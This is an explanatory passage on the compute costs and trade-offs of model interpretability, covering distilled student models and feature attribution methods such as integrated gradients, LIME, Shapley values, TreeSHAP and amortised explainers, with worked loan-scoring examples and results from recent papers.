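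These comparisons keep the student's training tokens equal, but not the total compute. By the rules of thumb, running the 8-billion-parameter teacher adds 157% to the compute needed to train the student, the same-size teacher adds 33% and the smallest adds 14%. The ordinary model got no extra training to make up for this difference. The study is good evidence against using the largest teacher available, but not that distillation beats longer training.

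In the equations above, the teacher affects the student only through its loss. Lu and Liu found this roughly true for text like the training data. On other kinds of text, however, smaller teachers trained on more tokens often produced better students than larger teachers with a lower loss.

More labelled text can reduce a student's general knowledge when the student is trained for a narrow task. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), students half the size of their teacher lost more general knowledge as the task data grew if they learned only the direct answers. Students that also learned from the teacher's written reasoning recovered some of that knowledge.

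All these scaling results come from particular ways of distilling. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Busbridge and colleagues' equations describe students that learn from the teacher's probabilities on existing text. Many companies instead have the teacher write new text and train the student on that. Busbridge and colleagues expect their broad findings to carry over to this method, but they did not test it.

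### A smaller network is still a black box

Distillation can have two different aims. One is compression, which produces a smaller network that takes less compute to run but is no easier to read. Inspecting every parameter of the 1-billion-parameter student, at one per second, would take 32 years. The other aim is interpretation, which produces a readable student, such as a short decision tree.

A readable student model can use far less compute than its teacher. On a diabetes dataset, Suh and Jha count 9.7 million basic logic operations per prediction for the teacher network and about 3,600 for one of the distilled logic networks. Most of that saving comes from the type of model rather than from distillation, since a logic network trained without a teacher needed 5,000.

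Suh and Jha also suggest that distillation can shorten the training of readable models. On a large income dataset, the usual search for good settings took 13 hours and gave a logic network with 82.64% accuracy. With a teacher and no search, they reached 82.60% in about three hours. But those three hours covered four training runs in parallel, so the saving in compute may be much smaller than the saving in time. They also did not try training a network with no search and no teacher, which might have done just as well.

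The two aims of distillation, compression and explainability, are easiest to confuse when a compressed model writes its own explanations. The student model that Pan and colleagues trained to advise on maths courses takes up 3.6 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop, so a school can keep its pupils' records private. These benefits come from compression, and the model is still a black box.

There is some evidence that distillation makes a network's parts easier to name. In *On the Impact of Knowledge Distillation for Model Interpretability*, Han and colleagues (2023) found that distilled image networks had more units that respond to a recognisable concept, such as an object or texture, than networks trained on the labels alone. They attribute this to the teacher's soft labels. The benefit comes from the teacher rather than the student's smaller size, and a network with more nameable units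 is still far from one that a person can follow from input to output.

Researchers might also study a compressed student in place of its teacher. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilled image networks developed internal features closer to the teacher's than networks trained on labels did, especially when data was scarce. However, Busbridge and colleagues found that the gap between the student's and teacher's probabilities widened as the teacher became more capable. Students are therefore least faithful to the strongest models, which people most need help to understand.

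Compression reliably reduces the compute needed for post hoc explanations. If an attribution method needs 2,000 reruns of a model, running them on a 1-billion-parameter student takes about as much compute as 29 reruns of a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The attributions then describe the student, which is fine if the student makes the decisions.

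## Why are feature attributions expensive to compute?

Attributing one prediction to its input features can take anywhere from about one extra pass through the model to more passes than any computer could finish. The number depends mainly on how many altered versions of the input the method has to try.

### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one input rises slightly. Backpropagation works backwards from the output and computes the gradient for every input in a single backward pass. For the bank's network, one forward and one backward pass take about 48,000 FLOPs, twice as many as the prediction alone.

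However, a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the predicted risk rises by half a percentage point for every £1,000 of debt up to £40,000, and then stays level. For an applicant who owes £50,000, the gradient for debt is zero, even though debt has raised the predicted risk by 20 percentage points.

Integrated gradients solves this problem by comparing the applicant with a baseline, such as somebody with no debt. It moves from the baseline to the applicant in a straight line and computes the gradient at many points along the way:

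attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x,

where f is the model's output, x is the applicant and x′ is the baseline. In the example, the gradient is 0.5 for the first four-fifths of the line and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.4 points per £1,000. Multiplying by the £50,000 difference gives 20 points. Tens to a few hundred steps usually give a good average, and 50 steps take about 2.4 million FLOPs on the bank's network.

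The attributions add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the baseline's, so they depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If both inputs are 0 in the baseline, each gets half the credit. If the first is 1 and the second is 0 in the baseline, the second gets all the credit.

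Both methods need access to the model's internals and an output that changes smoothly. They are useless for decision trees because a tree's predictions change only in jumps, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

### Fitting a line to altered copies

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs only the model's outputs:

1. It makes many copies of the application and changes some of the features in each.
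2. It runs the model on every copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports the coefficients as attributions.

This resembles Craig and colleagues' local linear models, except that LIME's linear model describes a prediction made by another model. LIME runs that other model 5,000 times per explanation by default (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026, *Rule of Thumb*). For the bank's network, that takes 120 million FLOPs, which is still a fraction of a second on a laptop. Because the copies are random, a second run can give somewhat different attributions.

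### Shapley values

Suppose the bank starts from its average score and reveals an applicant's features one at a time. Income alone moves the score by 10, debt alone by 20, and both together by 50. The features do more together than separately, so the bank needs a rule for dividing the extra 20 points. The Shapley value averages what each feature adds over every possible order:

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
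|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 10 | 40 |
| Debt first, then income | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

Income therefore gets 20 and debt 30. For d features, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every subset S of the features other than i. Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score when the bank knows only those features. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, this share is always one half.

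Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players in a game. He proved that no other rule has all four of these properties:

- The attributions add up to the whole change in the score.
- Features with interchangeable effects get equal attributions.
- A feature that never changes the score gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

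*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought several attribution methods into one framework based on Shapley values, called SHAP. The main argument for using so much compute on Shapley values is that they are the only attributions that satisfy a particular set of axioms. This result doesn't determine how to define v(S), the value assigned to a subset S of the features, and that choice affects both the attributions and the compute needed.

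### A million subsets for one applicant

Twenty features have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. But what a feature adds depends only on which features came before it, not on their order, so the bank only needs the score for each of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets.

The attribution method can't get these scores by leaving inputs blank, because the network always needs 20 numbers. Filling the gaps with zeros would distort the scores, because an income of zero is itself a warning sign. The usual solution is to copy the missing values from a background applicant, run the network, repeat this for many background applicants and average the results.

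With 100 background applicants, one explanation requires about 105 million model calls. At one millisecond each, they take 29 hours.

| Method | Model runs | FLOPs on the bank's network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, forward and backward | 48,000 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50, forward and backward | 2.4 million |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 120 million |
| Exact Shapley values | 105 million | 2.5 trillion |

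The last figure is about nine times the compute used to train the network. A bank that ran its small network in large batches could finish much sooner than 29 hours, but adding features would soon make the computation slow again. At the speed per call behind the 29-hour figure, 30 features take 3.4 years and 40 take about 3,500 years. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains that the work grows in proportion to the number of background samples but exponentially with the number of features. Halving the number of background applicants halves the time, and so does dropping a single feature.

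In practice, most tools try only a sample of the feature subsets, so their results are estimates. Rawal and colleagues give SHAP's default as 500 extra model calls.

### What a missing feature means

The interventional method of computing Shapley values copies missing values from background applicants, whatever the known features are. The conditional method averages only over applicants who share the known features. If the bank knows that somebody earns £200,000, the conditional method fills in the debts of people who earn that much, while the interventional method fills in the debts of applicants with any income.

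Suppose the application lists both annual income and monthly salary, which always match, and the network doesn't use the salary. Income moves the score by 10. The interventional method gives income 10 and salary 0, because changing the salary never changes the output. The conditional method gives each of them 5, because knowing either one reveals the other.

Interventional attributions are better for finding out which features the network uses, and conditional attributions are better for finding out which features carry information about its output. A conditional attribution could attribute a score to race even if the score was calculated without it, which is the mistake Rudin suspected in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. Interventional attributions have a different weakness, which is that they depend on the network's output for impossible applicants, such as somebody with an annual income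 of £200,000 and a monthly salary of £1,000.

The conditional method is also much harder to use. Among 100,000 loan records, only about 98 would match an applicant on ten evenly split, unrelated yes/no features, and probably none would match on 18. The bank would have to build a second model that predicts the missing features from the known ones for every subset, and its errors would distort the attributions. The two methods agree when the features are independent, but features such as income and debt rarely are.

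### Which models are hard to explain exactly

An algorithm might compute Shapley values without listing every subset, so the number of subsets alone doesn't prove that the problem is hard. In *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025) explain why, for independent features, the difficulty depends on how hard it is to compute the model's average output. An applicant's Shapley values add up to the model's prediction for that applicant minus this average. Anyone who could compute the Shapley values quickly could therefore subtract their sum from the prediction to get the average, so if the average is hard to compute, the Shapley values are too.

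Shapley attributions can also be computed from averages of the model's output. To find the attribution for income, suppose each of the other 19 features takes the applicant's value with probability p and a random value otherwise. The average effect of income then mixes its effects across small and large subsets in proportions that depend on p. Measuring this average at 20 values of p gives 20 equations, enough to find the total effect for each subset size. The Shapley formula uses only these totals. Each measurement is the difference between two averages, so 40 averages replace calculations for about a million subsets.

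The averages are easy to compute for some models:

- **Linear regression:** the average output is the output for the average applicant, so a feature's attribution is its weight times its distance from the average. If each £1,000 of debt adds 0.2 points and somebody owes £15,000 more than average, debt gets 3 points.
- **Decision trees:** the average output is each leaf's value times the share of applicants who reach it, added up over the leaves.

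Surprisingly, attributions for logistic regression are hard to compute, because the model converts a linear sum into a probability. The bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining the log-odds, which are still linear. Explaining a GAM without pairwise terms also takes almost no compute, because the interventional attribution for each feature is the height of its curve for that applicant minus the curve's average height.

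*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which combinations of model and method are tractable when features are correlated. In the table, "polynomial" means the compute grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means a polynomial algorithm would also yield one for well-known problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

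| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Polynomial | Hard |
| Decision trees | Polynomial | Hard |
| Ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Polynomial | Hard |
| Ensembles whose trees vote | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

For neural networks and voting trees, exact attribution values remain hard to compute even with a single baseline instead of a set of background applicants. The proof for voting trees starts from the classic hard problem of deciding whether any combination of yes/no settings satisfies a long list of conditions.

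1. Build one tree for each condition, which votes yes if the settings satisfy it. With three conditions, add two trees that always vote no. A majority of five is three, so the ensemble says yes only if all three conditions hold.
2. Add one more feature, a switch that must be on before any tree can vote yes.
3. Explain an input whose features are all "yes", against a baseline whose features are all "no". Each subset of features then corresponds to one combination of settings.
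4. The switch matters only for combinations that satisfy every condition. Its attribution is therefore above zero exactly when such a combination exists, so computing the attribution solves the original problem.

Ensembles that add up their trees' outputs avoid this problem because a feature's attribution for the total is the sum of its attributions for each tree. Boosted trees usually add up log-odds, so the bank can explain the total log-odds even if it uses a cut-off to approve or refuse loans.

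These results concern exact answers in the worst case. They don't rule out good estimates, or a quick exact answer for a particular network. A bank whose model uses 20 features can still run the full calculation for a few disputed cases.

### How TreeSHAP avoids listing the subsets

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a polynomial-time algorithm for trees. It computes attributions for each leaf of each tree separately and adds them up.

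Suppose the scores for income and debt above come from a small tree. The first split is on high debt, which one-third of past applicants had. The second split applies only to applicants with high debt and is on low income, which half of that group had. Applicants with both get 60 points and everyone else gets 0, so the average is 10. An applicant with high debt and low income is therefore 50 points above average.

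When a feature is missing, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights each by the share of past applicants who took it. This gives the same numbers as before. If debt is unknown and income is low, the 60-point leaf gets a weight of one-third and the score is 20, or 10 above average. If debt is high and income is unknown, the weight is one-half and the score is 30, or 20 above average.

TreeSHAP computes the attribution without listing the subsets. It needs only one total for each size of subset, because the Shapley formula gives subsets of the same size the same weight. For income, debt is the only other feature on the path to the leaf:

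- With no other feature known, the debt question has a weight of 1/3. Learning that income is low raises the weight of the income question from 1/2 to 1, so income adds 60 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 10.
- With one other feature known, the debt question has a weight of 1, so income adds 60 × 1 × 1/2 = 30.

The average is 20, as before. TreeSHAP can ignore features that aren't on the path to a leaf, because they can't affect whether an applicant reaches it. If ten features are on the path, the algorithm keeps 11 totals instead of evaluating 1,024 subsets, and updates the totals at each question on the way down.

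For T trees with up to L leaves each, a maximum depth of D and M features, this reduces the work from the order of T × L × 2^M to T × L × D². Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth ten, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. A later paper, *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019), estimated that methods that treat the model as a black box would need almost two days of processor time to compute reasonably precise attributions for a dataset of 10,745 visits by kidney patients, and more than three years to compute attributions for pairs of features.

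Newer algorithms are faster still. Linear TreeSHAP, described in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026), reduces the D² factor to D by treating the totals as the coefficients of a polynomial. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) obtains the Shapley weights by including each feature with probability p and averaging over all p from 0 to 1. Eight well-chosen values of p give this average exactly for paths with up to 16 features, and to within rounding error for the deeper trees in the paper's tests.

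On 12 tree ensembles, one alternative to TreeSHAP took between 0.002 and 7.7 seconds to explain 1,000 records on an ordinary processor, while TreeSHAP took between 0.003 and 51.8 seconds. The alternative was also more reliable on very deep trees. In one test, TreeSHAP's rounding errors became so large beyond a depth of 32 that its attributions no longer added up correctly.

This speed comes partly from the way TreeSHAP fills in missing features, which is neither interventional nor fully conditional. Wettenstein and colleagues note that it can give different explanations for equivalent trees. For example, suppose there were 12 past applicants. Four had high debt, three had low income, and two of these had both. A tree that asks about income first can make exactly the same predictions as the one above, but the attributions change:

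| How the bank fills in missing features | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP's shares, debt question first | 20 | 30 |
| TreeSHAP's shares, income question first | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Interventional | 27.5 | 22.5 |
| Conditional | 30 | 20 |

Each of the four rows adds up to 50 and follows the Shapley formula exactly, but the main reason for the applicant's score is debt in the first row and income in the others. TreeSHAP can also compute interventional values, which don't depend on the order of the questions, but the compute required grows with the number of background applicants. A bank that has to give customers reasons should probably accept that extra compute.

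### Exact shortcuts for other models

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists fast exact methods for several other kinds of model, including Gaussian processes and some graph neural networks. Each method relies on a particular structure in the model.

Attributions are easier to compute when a model multiplies the effects of its features. In a Cox model, a standard tool for predicting survival times, each feature multiplies the risk by some factor. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average over subsets then becomes a single integral over p from 0 to 1. If two features multiply a risk of 1 by 2 and by 3, the first gets (2 − 1) × ∫(1 − p + 3p) dp = 2 and the second gets 3, which add up to the rise from 1 to 6. On a survival problem with 396,065 features, where the number of subsets has about 119,000 digits, the exact calculation took about five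 minutes on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth reduced that to 0.36 seconds.

Neural networks rarely have a structure that makes exact Shapley values easy to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied a simplified kind of network whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values for these networks takes polynomial time if the width of the layers stays below a fixed limit, however many layers there are, but the problem remains hard if only the number of layers is limited. Width is therefore the main obstacle, at least for this kind of network, and the large networks in common use are very wide.

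Another option is to train a tree ensemble to imitate the network and run TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The attributions are exact for the ensemble, but they describe the network only as well as the ensemble imitates it.

### Language models

For a language model, the features are usually the tokens of the prompt. A prompt of 2,000 tokens has about 10⁶⁰² subsets, too many to compute exact Shapley values for individual tokens.

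Estimates are slow too, because each run takes so much compute. With a 70-billion-parameter model, processing a 2,000-token prompt once takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. SHAP's default of 500 runs takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷, as much as generating a million tokens. At one second per run, one SHAP explanation takes more than eight minutes, and LIME's 5,000 runs take 83 minutes. 500 runs are also too few to determine 2,000 separate attributions without further assumptions.

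Gradients are much quicker, since one backward pass covers all 2,000 input tokens. But they require the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI do not release for their leading models. Integrated gradients also runs the model on inputs partway between words, which correspond to no real text. Each backward pass handles only one output number, so attributing each token of a 300-token answer takes 300 passes.

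Rawal and colleagues point out that when a model returns only a yes or no, altering a few words usually leaves the answer the same, so most runs reveal little about which words matter. It is also unclear how to represent a missing word. Deleting it can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and filling the gap with plausible text requires another language model.

More model runs do not necessarily produce attributions that agree better with human judgment. Rawal and colleagues tested several methods on a fairly small language model that predicts the outcomes of court appeals, and checked whether the attributions matched the passages that human annotators had marked as important. SHAP scored 0.74 on a version of AUC, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62, although LIME used ten times as many runs as SHAP. Random attributions scored 0.47. The test measures agreement with people rather than fidelity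 to the model, which may have relied on passages that a lawyer would ignore.

The simplest way to reduce the number of subsets is to explain larger pieces of the input. Chen and colleagues do this for vibration signals from machinery by grouping neighbouring points into patches of size k, which reduces the number of subsets from 2^d to 2^(d/k). A 2,000-token prompt divided into ten paragraphs has only 1,024 subsets, which take about 17 minutes to evaluate at one second each. The attributions are exact for paragraphs, but they can't show which sentence or word within a paragraph mattered.

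## What do faster attributions give up?

Computing an attribution does not change the network's predictions, so its AUC stays the same. A shortcut in the calculation can reduce only the explanation's accuracy, by giving an applicant different numbers from those the full calculation would give.

### Sampling the subsets

Exact Shapley values for one applicant require scores for about a million subsets of the 20 features. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, estimates them from a few hundred. It treats the problem as a regression, and looks for one number per feature so that the numbers for any set of known features add up to roughly the change in the score. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-Shapley*, write this as minimising

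Σ w(S) × [ v(∅) + Σ φᵢ − v(S) ]², with w(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ].

The inner sum covers the features in subset S, v(∅) is the score with no features known, and C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The attributions must also add up to the total change in the score.

In the earlier example, income alone moved the score by 10, debt alone by 20 and both together by 50. The separate effects add up to only 30. Of all the pairs that add up to 50, the closest to those effects is 20 for income and 30 for debt, each off by 10. These are the Shapley values.

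With 20 features, the formula gives a subset of one feature about 49,000 times the weight of a subset of ten. KernelSHAP draws subsets with probability proportional to their weights, runs the network on them and fits the regression to that sample. As in an opinion poll, the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. If 500 subsets leave a standard error of 2 percentage points in the attribution for debt, it takes 2,000 to reduce the error to 1 point and 50,000 to reduce it to 0.2 points.

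Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured this rate in *GRAIL* for a related method that averages over random orders of revealing the features. The error was proportional to the number of orders raised to the power −0.495, almost exactly the −0.5 of the square-root rule. With 128 orders, the standard error was still about 14% of a typical attribution, but the ranking of the features already had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from the longest run. Ranking the features therefore takes far fewer samples than estimating their attributions precisely.

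The error also depends on the model. If the effects of the features add up, KernelSHAP's regression fits perfectly, and even a small sample gives the exact answer as long as the subsets are varied enough. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, checked their KernelSHAP code against the exact values for a logistic regression and found differences below five millionths. This is good evidence that the code works, but not that sampling error is small for their neural networks and random forests, in which features interact.

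Balfaqih and Arief used 10,000 model runs for each SHAP explanation, combining 400 subsets with 25 background shipments. They explained only 100 of the 1,193 test shipments in each split of the data, but with six models and 20 random splits, this still took 120 million runs. LIME used a tenth as many runs per shipment and did nearly as well. Replacing the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their averages changed the predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 points for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features.

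The largest disagreements in the study were between models, and more sampling would not have removed them. On average, two models' top-five lists shared only 44% of their combined features, even though the models' accuracies were within four points of each other. Much of this disagreement is probably due to the Rashomon effect, in which similarly accurate models rely on different features.

### Getting more from each run

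SIM-Shapley draws subsets in small batches and keeps a running average of the estimates. It penalises large updates, which often come from an unrepresentative batch, and stops when the largest standard error is a small fraction of the range of the attributions. A second version also discards batches that would make the estimate much noisier. Fan and colleagues report computing time savings of up to 85%. The table shows results for whichever version was faster on each dataset.

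| Data | KernelSHAP | SIM-Shapley | Correlation between their attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 3.11 s | 0.45 s | 0.98 |
| Bank marketing | 7.49 s | 1.73 s | 0.98 |
| Airbnb prices | 3.20 s | 1.62 s | 0.91 |
| Bike rentals | 12.62 s | 8.48 s | 0.96 |

The saving was only a third on the bike data. The correlations also compare one estimate with another, so they don't show how far either method is from the exact values. When Fan and colleagues applied both methods to a model of deaths in hospital, only six features appeared in the top ten of both KernelSHAP and the second version of SIM-Shapley.

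LIME wastes runs differently, by scattering altered copies at random, so that many land too far from the original application to get more than a tiny weight. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) instead places the copies where they make the fitted line most precise, which for a single feature means two clusters at equal distances on either side of the original. In a test on a simple curve, with ten copies per explanation, this method had a lower average error than LIME at almost all of the 11 points tried. A loan application has many more features than this curve. Finding a suitable neighbourhood in the test also took repeated runs of LIME, which on a slow model would use up the time saved.

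### Training a second model to explain the first

An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to predict attributions, so that each new explanation takes a single pass. FastSHAP introduced the idea for Shapley values in 2022. For the bank, training would repeat these steps:

1. Pick a past applicant and a random subset of features, using KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Run the bank's network to get the score when only those features are known.
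3. Have the explainer read the whole application and output 20 attributions.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference between the change in the score and the sum of the attributions for the known features.

FastSHAP trains its explainer without correct Shapley values. But the loss is KernelSHAP's regression loss averaged over all applicants, so an explainer that minimised it perfectly would output the exact values. FastSHAP also adjusts each feature's attribution by the same amount so that the attributions add up to the whole change in the score.

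The bank can reduce KernelSHAP's sampling error by running it for longer, but this doesn't reduce the error that remains in an amortised explainer. The explainer gives the same answer every time, which can make a wrong attribution look reliable.

Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, extended FastSHAP to models that predict physical quantities, such as the flow of a fluid, from measurements on a grid of any size. They compared several methods against a long sampling run that used 300,000 model runs per explanation. KernelSHAP used 1,024 model runs for the smaller grids and 2,048 for the grids with 1,024 points. The table shows each method's typical correlation with the long sampling run.

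| Problem | Grid points | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation (a simple model of fluid flow) | 64 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Burgers equation | 256 | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Burgers equation | 1,024 | 0.050 | 0.958 | 0.900 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.970 | 0.729 | 0.996 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.136 | 0.898 | 0.923 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.991 | 0.916 | 0.946 |

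KernelSHAP's attributions were almost worthless on the largest grids, where it had only two runs for each unknown. An amortised explainer can therefore be more accurate than sampling when the sample is too small. Integrated gradients did about as well as OperatorSHAP on most of the problems, and took only 1.5 to 1.9 times as long where it was equally faithful. However, it gave every input zero credit when Stiller and colleagues turned the output into a yes/no decision. OperatorSHAP still had a correlation of 0.99 on the Burgers equation with 64 points.

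Results for text are similar. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) found that an amortised explainer was more faithful than KernelSHAP with 200 samples but less faithful than slower methods.

### A thousand times faster on heartbeats

GRAIL explains models that read signals such as electrocardiograms. It attributes the prediction to named parts of a heartbeat, such as the sharp spike when the main chambers contract. To hide one part, it generates a plausible replacement instead of a flat line, which no real heart would produce. This takes 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. Menadjiev and colleagues trained amortised versions that are up to about 1,000 times faster.

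Faithfulness here is the correlation between the importance assigned to each part of the signal and how much the prediction changes when GRAIL replaces that part. The paper gives conflicting figures for how much faithfulness is lost. The main text reports 0.556 for the fast version on heartbeats and 0.872 for the full method, but the detailed results give the full method 0.828 on heartbeats and 0.872 on artificial signals. The detailed results also include a slower amortised version, which scored 0.776 on heartbeats and took 0.035 seconds, about 1/360 of the full method's typical time in that test. The loss on heartbeats is therefore about 0.05 for the slower version and at least 0.27 for the faster one. On artificial signals, even the slower version dropped to 0.556.

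The slower amortised version beat KernelSHAP, which scored 0.662 on the same heartbeats. But the test hides parts of the signal the same way GRAIL does, which favours GRAIL. When Menadjiev and colleagues used a cruder method to hide them, KernelSHAP scored 0.478 and the full version of GRAIL scored 0.374.

### When the training pays off

An amortised explainer saves compute overall once the number of explanations exceeds the training compute divided by the compute saved per explanation. Stiller and colleagues put this threshold at between 11,000 and 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and on which method OperatorSHAP replaces.

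GRAIL breaks even much sooner because its full method is so slow. The slower amortised version learned from full explanations of 400 to 1,000 signals, which take two to five hours to produce at 17.9 seconds each. Excluding the time to train the explainer, it makes up those hours after explaining about the same number of new heartbeats. At 70 beats a minute, one patient produces 1,000 in about a quarter of an hour. The full method would fall behind immediately, because about 21 heartbeats pass while it explains one.

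A bank with 100,000 applicants a year could fall below or above OperatorSHAP's range. Whenever the bank retrains its network, the old explainer no longer matches it, and the count of explanations starts again from zero. Stiller and colleagues accept that few people outside industry need so many explanations of one unchanged model.

### Explaining without running the model again

Rule of Thumb, a method that Rawal and colleagues propose, needs no extra runs of the model. It takes predictions that the model has already made and fits a single additive model to them:

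prediction ≈ F( G + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + … ),

where G is a constant and F turns the total into a probability. Training hides random features, so that the sum gives a reasonable guess from whichever ones remain. The value of f₂ for an applicant's debt is then the attribution for debt. In effect, the method distils the black box into a GAM and reads the attributions off its curves.

For the model that predicts court appeals, Rule of Thumb took 1,160 seconds to produce the first explanation and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each later one. SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. Rule of Thumb's attributions agreed slightly better with the passages that human annotators had marked, scoring 0.77 against SHAP's 0.74.

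Rule of Thumb gives up detail about individual cases. If the bank used it, two applicants with the same debt would get the same attribution for debt, even if the network counts debt against only the self-employed. Like conditional Shapley values, it can also give credit to a feature that the network ignores, such as the monthly salary in the earlier example. Its explanation can also be the opposite of SHAP's. For one 30-year-old in a diabetes dataset, age lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb but raised it according to SHAP.

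### Energy

Stadler and colleagues call their version of LIME "green" because an explanation that needs 5,000 model runs can multiply the energy used for each prediction, but they count runs and do not measure electricity. Rawal and colleagues likewise infer an environmental benefit from shorter running times.

Running times allow a rough estimate of energy use. If a computer draws 100 watts, one SHAP explanation of a court case uses about 0.04 kilowatt-hours. Explaining all 101 cases in that test would use about 3.7 kilowatt-hours with SHAP and 0.03 with Rule of Thumb.

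The total number of model runs also depends on how many predictions need an explanation. If each explanation takes 500 runs and the bank explains one decision in 100, it runs the model six times per decision on average, including the run that makes the prediction. If it explained every decision, it would run the model 501 times per decision.

### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

If an explanation really describes how a model uses its features, somebody should be able to predict the model's outputs from it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test of four methods:

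- **Partial dependence** plots the average prediction if every applicant had a certain income and kept their other features.
- **Accumulated local effects** add up how the predictions change as income rises in small steps, using only applicants with about that income at each step.
- **SHAP and LIME** explain one case at a time, so the researchers sorted the cases into 20 groups by income, averaged the attributions for income in each group and joined the averages into a curve.

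They rebuilt each prediction for a new case by reading the height of each feature's curve and adding the heights to a constant. They did this for random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines on 13 real datasets, with 20 random splits of each. The first two columns show R², the share of the variation in the black box's predictions that the curves recovered. The last column shows how well the rebuilt predictions ranked the real outcomes on the eight datasets with yes/no targets.

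| Source of the predictions | R², curves as given | R², curves rescaled | AUC on real outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black boxes (average of the four kinds) | – | – | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the outcomes | – | – | 0.900 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the outcomes | – | – | 0.883 |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
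| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

The test responds to what the curves contain. When the researchers shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, R² fell from 0.798 to −0.416, worse than always guessing the average prediction. Rescaling helped LIME most because its curves were too flat. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the flatness to a penalty that shrinks LIME's coefficients.

A control that used none of these methods recovered much of what they do. The researchers plotted the black box's average prediction against each feature and rescaled the curves, which gave an R² of 0.781. SHAP scored about 0.04 higher, and LIME scored lower.

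No method is best for every dataset. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive copy of the model. Any remaining difference from the model comes from interactions between features. On all five artificial datasets with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. Real features are rarely independent, and SHAP was better on 12 of the 13 real datasets. The researchers also left out a dataset on which partial dependence failed badly for one model, so the averages probably overstate how well partial dependence works.

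Partial dependence could still be the better choice for the bank. With the study's settings, each curve takes 7,500 model runs, so curves for 20 features take 150,000. That many runs would produce 300 SHAP explanations at 500 runs each, but the bank can reuse the same curves for every applicant. After rescaling, the partial dependence curves recover only 0.018 less of the variation than SHAP's curves do.

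### Do these results favour explaining black boxes?

Selbæk and Hammer think their results weigh somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models, but they don't consider the question settled. The GAM was less accurate than the black boxes, with an AUC 0.017 lower. Predictions rebuilt from SHAP had an AUC within 0.005 of the GAM's. A bank could therefore keep the more accurate black box and show people curves that carry almost as much information about the outcomes as the GAM's.

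But the same figures support Rudin's argument too. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, which none of these curves can show. If they are right, SHAP's curves explain the part of the black box that a GAM could have reproduced and leave out the part that makes it more accurate. A GAM's curves also describe the GAM exactly, while SHAP's curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's predictions. The GAM in this study had no pairwise terms, so an EBM might have closed some of the gap in AUC.

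The test somewhat understates how well SHAP explains single decisions. An applicant's exact SHAP values always add up to their prediction, including the effects of interactions. The researchers lose information when they average these values into curves. Even so, an applicant who sees 30 points for debt can't tell how many of those points depend on income.

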